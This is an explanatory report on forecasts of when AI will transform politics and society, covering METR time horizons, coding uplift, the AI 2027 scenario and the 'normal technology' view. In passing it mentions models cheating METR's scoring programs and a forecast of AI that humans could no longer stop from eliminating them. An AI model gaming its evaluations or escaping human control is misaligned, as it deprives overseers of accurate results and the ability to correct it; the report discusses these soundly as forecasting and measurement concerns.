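# When AI might transform politics and society, and whether action now can change the outcome

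## What is being forecast, and how a date is put on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming, analysis and planning. Since the early 2020s a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, have built increasingly capable general-purpose systems. Forecasters in a small field try to predict when these systems will change economies and governments as much as electricity or the steam engine did. Their forecasts differ by decades. Several leaders of the frontier companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, by about 2030. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to spread through the economy.

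In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that part of this disagreement is only apparent. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. The rest of the disagreement is real, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still predict very different dates.

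### From a laboratory result to a political one

Talk of "when AI arrives" conflates at least five events: a system in a laboratory can do something new, a company sells a product that does it, people and firms use the product, the economy changes measurably, and political power or institutions shift. Sarma and colleagues use three stages (capability, deployment and societal transformation), but the finer division is useful because a product can go unused and politics can change before the economy does.

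The gaps between these events range from weeks to decades. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. But Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. They doubt that AI must repeat that delay, because software spreads over existing networks and a capable enough system might help to organise its own adoption.

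The events also don't have to happen in order. A model that finds weaknesses in software can matter to national security while only a few hundred people have access to it, long before any productivity statistic changes. A government worried about weapons therefore needs forecasts of capability, while one planning unemployment insurance can track adoption and wages instead.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), for example, dated several of these events separately in *My AI Opinions*. He gave calendar years for AGI and then estimated how long after AGI each of the other events would come.

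| Event | Alexander's forecast | Year, adding medians |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs (his definition of AGI) | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | 2034 |
| AI is obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 50% chance within 4 years of AGI | 2038 |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 50% chance within 10 years | 2044 |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of technical progress in a year | 50% chance within 10 years | 2044 |
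| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 50% chance within 10 years | 2044 |

Alexander also described the scenario he finds most likely, in which AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s. Someone quoting him could therefore accurately report 2031, 2034, 2038, the late 2030s or 2044, depending on the event and on whether they used his most likely scenario or his midpoint estimates.

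The right-hand column adds medians, which is exact only if an early AGI is always followed by short waits. If the waits are independent, the median total is usually later than that sum. For example, two independent waits, each with a constant chance of ending each year and a median of ten years, have a combined median of about 24 years, not 20. Alexander's waits are probably linked, since he thinks AI that speeds up AI research would both bring AGI forward and shorten the waits that follow.

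### Terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and the definitions differ enough to move a forecast date by years. Alexander defines it as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a commercially available system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system that met Alexander's definition could still fail this one because it cost too much to run.

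Two phrasings of what looks like the same question can produce very different answers. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 for the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, the median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time deployment takes. That explanation is doubtful, because Grace and colleagues asked when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply, not when employers would install them. Much of the gap seems to come from the wording, and Sarma and colleagues list wording effects among the weaknesses of surveys.

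Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Some authors use the phrase only for when AI does all or nearly all of the research. AI already writes code and helps design experiments at AI companies, which meets the looser definition but not the stricter one, so the distinction matters when a company announces that its models are "building themselves".

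### Yardsticks for transformation

Societal transformation here means change in the economy, work or government on the scale of electrification or industrialisation, or larger. For the economy, the usual yardstick is the growth rate of output, which is easier to picture as a doubling time. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is 28 years at 2.5% growth, just under 18 at 4%, and about 2.6 at 30%. After a decade, an economy is 28% larger at 2.5% growth, 48% larger at 4%, and almost fourteen times larger at 30%. A decade of 4% growth would be very good for a rich country, but most of its citizens would still recognise their surroundings. Forecasters who speak of "transformative AI" often mean growth closer to 30%, since a common working definition is a tenfold acceleration of growth.

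The share of work automated is closer to ordinary experience, but more ambiguous. It can mean the share of tasks or of whole jobs, and it can cover what AI could do or only what it actually does. Alexander's table puts ten years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them.

Forecasters have borrowed the Technological Richter Scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* to describe effects that output and employment figures miss. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes the book at length. The scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so each level has ten times the impact of the one below. Inventions at each level are also about a tenth as common as those one level down. A level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, a 2 is an idea its inventor uses privately, a 3 is a patent or prototype, a 4 is something a customer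 pays for, and a 5 is a leader in its category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. Level 6 inventions are candidates for technology of the year, with Post-it notes at the bottom of the level and the video recorder near the top. Level 7 inventions, such as credit cards and social media, are candidates for technology of the decade. Cars, electricity and the internet are 8s, candidates for technology of the century. Fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press are 9s. A 10 begins a new epoch for the planet, and Silver's example is AI taking the dominant position from humans.

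On this scale, transformation begins at about 8, the level the Forecasting Research Institute's experts consider most likely for AI in 2040. The scale has no unit of measurement, and placing an invention on it is subjective. Silver put the blockchain in the 7s, for example, but readers polled by Mowshowitz ranked it well below various inventions in the 6s. Mowshowitz contends that models of the 2024 generation would reach 8 even if progress stopped. He also thinks AI would be unlikely to stay at 9, because AI good enough to rival agriculture in importance would soon help build something that deserves a 10. If that is right, forecasters should not put much probability on the middle of the scale without explaining what would stop AI from rising further.

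### What AI can do in December 2026

The evaluation organisation METR rates AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

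Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that METR's human testers are new to each codebase, and that someone who worked on it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that AI can replace an employee for three days. By METR's rule of thumb, models with a 50% success rate always succeed on about a third of the tasks, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the second group.

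### How forecasters arrive at a date

Trend extrapolation takes a measured quantity and projects its trend forward. Suppose AI needed a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, to take over some job. Getting there from 27 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which would be complete in autumn 2028 if each took 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 at the seven-month pace that held until mid-2024. These dates depend heavily on the 2,000-hour assumption. The AI Futures Project, which has used time horizons in this way, acknowledges that nobody knows which horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

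Growth models replace the straight line with equations. The modeller specifies how computing power, human researchers and AI labour combine to produce progress, then runs the equations forward in time. In these models, AI that helps with research can speed up progress. The modeller has to state every assumption, but the date is only as reliable as the inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model compared available computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median date of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that the same kind of model gives a central date of around 2030 with newer trend data.

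Historical comparison bases a forecast on how long similar efforts have taken and ignores the details of current systems. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, used only the inputs to AI research and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. In a simple version of this reasoning, a forecaster who starts with a 1 in 100 chance of success in the first year, and then sees 65 years of failure, should put the next year's chance at 1 in 165. The method is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it leaves out anything we might learn from a 27-hour time horizon.

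Expert panels collect probabilities from researchers, economists or superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, but a good record on short-range questions about geopolitics may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the preceding 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

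Scenario writing produces a detailed story, usually without a probability. The think tank CFG's *The future of AI* builds five scenarios, each with two endings, by varying mainly whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Officials can test a proposed policy against all ten endings. Because scenarios carry dates, events can also show them to be wrong. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but METR's measurements did not show that.

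### Reading a median, a range and a condition

Most of these methods produce a probability distribution over years, and newspapers tend to print its median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event an even chance. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, but his middle 50% runs from 2027 to 2045. That range extends seven years before the median and eleven years after it. Forecasts are usually skewed this way when an event could come much later than expected but only a little sooner. The skew is also why his most likely single scenario has AGI arriving in 2031, before his median.

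A forecaster's median date for AGI can change even if their views don't. If 2027 ends without AGI, and Alexander learns nothing else, he must rule out the years to which he gave 25% of his probability. His new median would be the date that splits the remaining 75% in half, which falls roughly midway between 2034 and 2045. That would move his median more than five years later, to about 2039, and a headline about experts "pushing back" AGI would reflect only the passage of time.

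Many published medians are conditional, which means that they hold only if some stated assumption holds. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, a majority of panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The year 2050, which appears in the institute's own headline, is the experts' median *if* that happens. Multiplying through gives only a 40% chance by 2050, and the year in which the overall chance reaches one half falls around 2057. (This is rough, because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's view.)

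The AI Futures Project attaches a different kind of condition to its forecasts, which now describe what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Until August 2026 its members had not settled on this, and some were forecasting the actual future while others assumed that nobody slows AI down. One member, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance that by January 2030 the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That figure leaves out any delay that governments might impose, so a reader who accepts Halstead's technical reasoning but expects governments to slow AI down should give a lower probability.

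## The case that transformation is a few years away

People who expect AI to transform society within a few years mostly rely on the same chain of reasoning:

1. AI abilities have grown along steep, fairly steady trends, and the trends will probably continue for at least a few more years.
2. AI will take over programming before other skilled work, because software is easy to check and AI companies have every reason to automate their own engineering.
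3. AI research will follow, since it consists largely of programming and of choosing and interpreting experiments, and AI is improving at both.
4. Automated research will soon produce AI that can do all white-collar work, and an economy and a political system that depend on human labour can't stay as they are after that.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version. It is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, predicted with his co-authors that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

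Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a similar view. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He also wrote that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all predicted AGI within five years. All three run companies that raise money on such expectations, so their forecasts are weak evidence without the measurements that support them.

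### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the evidence for steep trends comes from METR's time horizons. METR assembled 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid timings and uses an expert's figure instead.

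METR then runs each AI model on every task six times, checks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program, and fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The right-hand side equals zero when *t* is 2 to the power α/β, and this value is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. Both horizons measure how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

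*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the measure in 2025. It gives OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes and finds that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than a threefold increase each year. As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that were hard enough. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026), and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update therefore added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found the horizons of up to 27 hours and the 3.6-month doubling time described above, which amounts to a tenfold increase each year. Models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding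 and optimisation.

### How far the trend can carry a forecast

A forecaster who extrapolates an exponential trend can get its level wrong and still come close on the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers. This would bias the doubling time, because stronger testers would have finished faster and made the hard tasks look shorter than they are.

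Nguyen and Fithian also question whether multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That makes some of the growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, less impressive than it looked. The finding casts less doubt on the recent trend, where horizons are longer than 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

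How capable AI is depends heavily on the kind of task. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which is training on automatic feedback about whether the model succeeded. This works well when a program can check the answer, but Newsroom America reported that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR reports that scores drop substantially when people judge an AI's work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic scorer. It expects time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete as measured by how long they take people, to differ by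 several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Because AI's time horizon grows exponentially, a large lag on some kind of work need not rule out short timelines. If the horizon on that work were a hundred times shorter than on METR's tasks but grew equally fast, it would be only two years behind. Slower growth on that work would delay the forecast more.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides some evidence of slower growth. It compares METR-style projections with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by 18 months without slowing it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between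 June and October than the projections did. This finding covers only four months at one company, but it is the best evidence against the short-timelines case that comes from the research work AI is supposed to take over next.

The benchmark trend itself may also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the recent pace partly to companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which they can do only until it takes up a sizeable share of their spending. The analysis predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures show no sign of one yet.

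### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Forecasters like this metric because it measures real work, but the evidence on its current size is poor.

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. AI made them 19% slower, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR suspects is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR has since tried other methods, such as the automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts mentioned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When Anthropic surveyed its employees, their estimates were much higher, averaging 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Ryan Greenblatt,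 an AI safety researcher, privately estimated the uplift for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7. Kokotajlo weighed all of this in August and settled on 2 for coding.

His simple forecast extrapolates the *excess* uplift, which is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. He estimated that the excess doubles every five months. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He estimated that a company would reach this point at an uplift of about 20. To get there, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

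| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift needed | Doublings | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.89 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 12 months | 20 | 4.25 | November 2030 |

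Even an uplift of 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, gives a date in 2030, though it would mean that AI barely helps programmers. The date therefore depends less on whether today's uplift is 1.2 or 4 than on the doubling time, for which the evidence is weaker.

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys of its employees, whose reported uplift from AI rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because the last survey coincided with Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend, and then to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He reasoned that employees' exaggeration would not distort the growth rate unless the exaggeration was itself growing. That reasoning fails if the true uplift started at or below 1, because there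 was then no excess to double and no doubling time to calculate. Developers in METR's trial reported an uplift of 1.25, the same as Anthropic's starting figure, because they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but their true uplift was about 0.84.

### The AI Futures model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project built this calculation into a larger model. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power a company uses in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Computing power, human researchers and AI labour produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute, and AI with more effective compute can do more of the research. The modellers use three methods, which they call anchors, to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

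The time-horizon anchor uses METR's trend and a guess about the horizon an Automated Coder would need. That guess is uncertain, and the modellers acknowledge that people also disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. They say the answer can change the forecast enormously.

With the uplift anchor, the modellers enter the present uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the rest. The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the model, so uplift growth looks exponential for a while and then speeds up near full automation. In the median run, an Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 32. Kokotajlo used 20 in the simple version because AI can also complete coding work in less efficient ways than people do.

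The revenue anchor extrapolates from the leading AI developer's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score and was rising by about 15 points a year. The modellers guess how much revenue a company would have on the day it achieved an Automated Coder and calculate when the trend reaches that amount. Since they expect revenue growth to slow, they use a current rate of five to seven times a year. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers.

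Each forecaster chose weights for the three anchors, and they gave uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him roughly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the anchors are not really independent, because they all use the same projection of effective compute and he chose the parameters for each. The team said that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters but might have been biased anyway, and that Eli Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift figures.

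The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the team's overall forecasts combine the model's output with intuition. In August, Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. The model gave Brendan Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. He also lowered its figure for 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

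### titotal's critique

The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 was cruder. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the assumption, to which the model gave a lot of weight, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes *T* months, all future doublings together take

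*T* (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T* months.

If *T* is 4.5, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months, whether it starts at an hour or at a second. The assumed shape of the curve therefore guarantees an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. titotal argued that this shape had been given little justification and fitted past data badly. METR's own tests support the second criticism. An exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which, like the assumed curve, reaches infinity at a fixed date.

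Lifland accepted some of the criticisms in his reply but defended the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that AI that could do any task a human can, however long, would have an unlimited horizon, so if such AI is possible, the curve has to bend upwards at some point. This is a fair argument that a bend will come, but it gives no reason to think that the bend has started or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

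Lifland had never fully trusted the model. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, while his own median was 2030. In August, he said 2030 now looked like the better estimate. The team released a rebuilt model in December 2025 and has since made uplift its main anchor, so the model depends less on the disputed curve.

### How the dates have moved

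Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table lists his medians, but they are not all for the same event, so only rows that name the same event are comparable.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AGI | About 2029 |
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
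| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in AI ability that recursive self-improvement could cause. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder because it needs "research taste", the judgement to pick promising experiments and interpret them, as well as coding ability. A company that had one would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

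*AI 2027* is set in 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely single year when they published it, but it was not their median forecast. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. He and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. So it would be unfair to call the forecast wrong if 2027 passes uneventfully, even though the title encourages readers to judge it by that year.

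The April 2026 revision shows how much a forecast can depend on a few judgements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut, from three years to one, the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays constant at four months, the second change removes 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half in total, and a good part of that came from his impression of one model.

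### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked its dated predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February 2026, they found that overall progress on the quantitative predictions was about 0.65 times as fast as in the scenario, and said most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. With more data, they raised the figure to about 0.75 in July, and in August they gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9. At a pace of 0.75, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. They calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at a pace of 0.6.

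The grade depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave a grade between 0.58 and 0.66, while the median individual prediction scored 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the category averages were more informative.

Their biggest error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. They predicted it would rise, but the survey they chose to measure it has shown no increase. They suspect they picked a bad measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of computing power by mid-2026, but they had seen no sign of that.

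Coding uplift was a more awkward miss. In February it stood at only 17% of what the forecasters had predicted, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. But uplift is more central to the scenario's mechanism than benchmark scores or data-centre construction, which had pulled the average up. Revenue at the leading AI companies came closer, at 80% of the predicted level in February, and later overtook the prediction. Chinese models trail American ones by about four months on the Epoch index, close to the scenario's six months.

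Good grades for 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence for the most dramatic prediction in *AI 2027*, that AI research will accelerate sharply after 2026. Until then the scenario mostly continues existing trends, and the authors graded it before the predicted acceleration was due.

### The November 2026 forecast

By November the team thought the acceleration had begun. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They disagree on whether Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is more likely than not to arrive before 2028. Their individual estimates of that chance range from 35% to 65%.

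Their main reason was METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, METR found that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had gained about 15 points a year on a composite benchmark score before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. This is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. *AI 2027* reaches that pace around April 2027, which would put real progress about five months ahead of the scenario, whereas three months earlier it had been behind.

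One researcher at Anthropic said they used to need a day or two to code an idea and get the experiment running, and that they now try more ideas because AI does that part. Other staff said they give an agent ten ideas at once.

The 1.9 is much better supported than the 1.7. METR could publish the benchmark trend behind the 1.9, although different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give values from 1.1 to 2.9. For the share due to AI, readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI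 in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he still considers METR's conclusion obvious.

Lifland and colleagues turned the estimate into dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher by several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
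| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift as employees report it, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive on the team, the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of that size by November. A mismatch that large means that either the measurement or the model is off. Keeping only the few runs that match the measurement assumes that the measurement is right and that the rest of the model still works. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model went wrong somewhere but have not settled on why. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date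 moved later. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, and their dates cluster between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Most of these methods also assume that AI's research taste will keep up with its coding. The limited evidence supports this. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI on this skill, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts. But the tests used problems with verifiable answers, so they share the weakness of METR's time horizons. On open-ended work, METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them.

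The last step of the argument, from automated research to a transformed society, is the least supported by measurement. It depends on how much progress speeds up once AI does the research, and on whether businesses and governments then use what it produces. The forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to AI that could automate all white-collar work. Their 35–65% figure is the probability that such AI exists before 2028, not that it has replaced office workers by then.

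All of these dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a substantial slowdown, and they consider it so urgent that they published in a hurry, with a warning about possible modelling errors.

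## The case that transformation will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people, companies and governments will take decades to reorganise around new AI capabilities, however fast laboratories develop them. They don't think AI progress has stalled.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that transformation will take decades. The title is meant as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat the technology. The essay presents its scenario as the median outcome but gives no probabilities.

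### Speed limits at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both of these from people's decisions to use the products. Each happens at its own pace. For a World Bank conference, Narayanan laid the scheme out in four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
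| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last mile of engineering; unreliable performance |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Time horizons belong in the first row and coding uplift in the second. Forecasters who expect transformation within a few years have measured little in the bottom two rows, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay.

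Safety is the limit Narayanan and Kapoor stress most for work in which mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few variables. The two attribute this largely to safety, because a complicated model is hard to test for every situation in which it might be used. A sepsis detection tool made by the records company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

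Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, since better cars can drive in more places and collect better data. But the process took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in gaining any knowledge that requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy.

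Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by this report's standard they are forecasting a societal transformation, but a slow one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that they expect larger effects on work than most economists who study the question do. They also don't use "normal" to mean predictable. They note that harmful attachments to chatbots took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title but doubt that it would have got the point across. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, objects that humanlike AI would start a debate about legal personhood, which would be very odd for a normal technology. That is a fair complaint about the word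 "normal", but it doesn't affect the argument about timing.

### How American factories adopted electricity

Their main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David made this comparison famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo & the Computer*. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had spread so widely without raising productivity. David replied that someone in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, which generate electricity.

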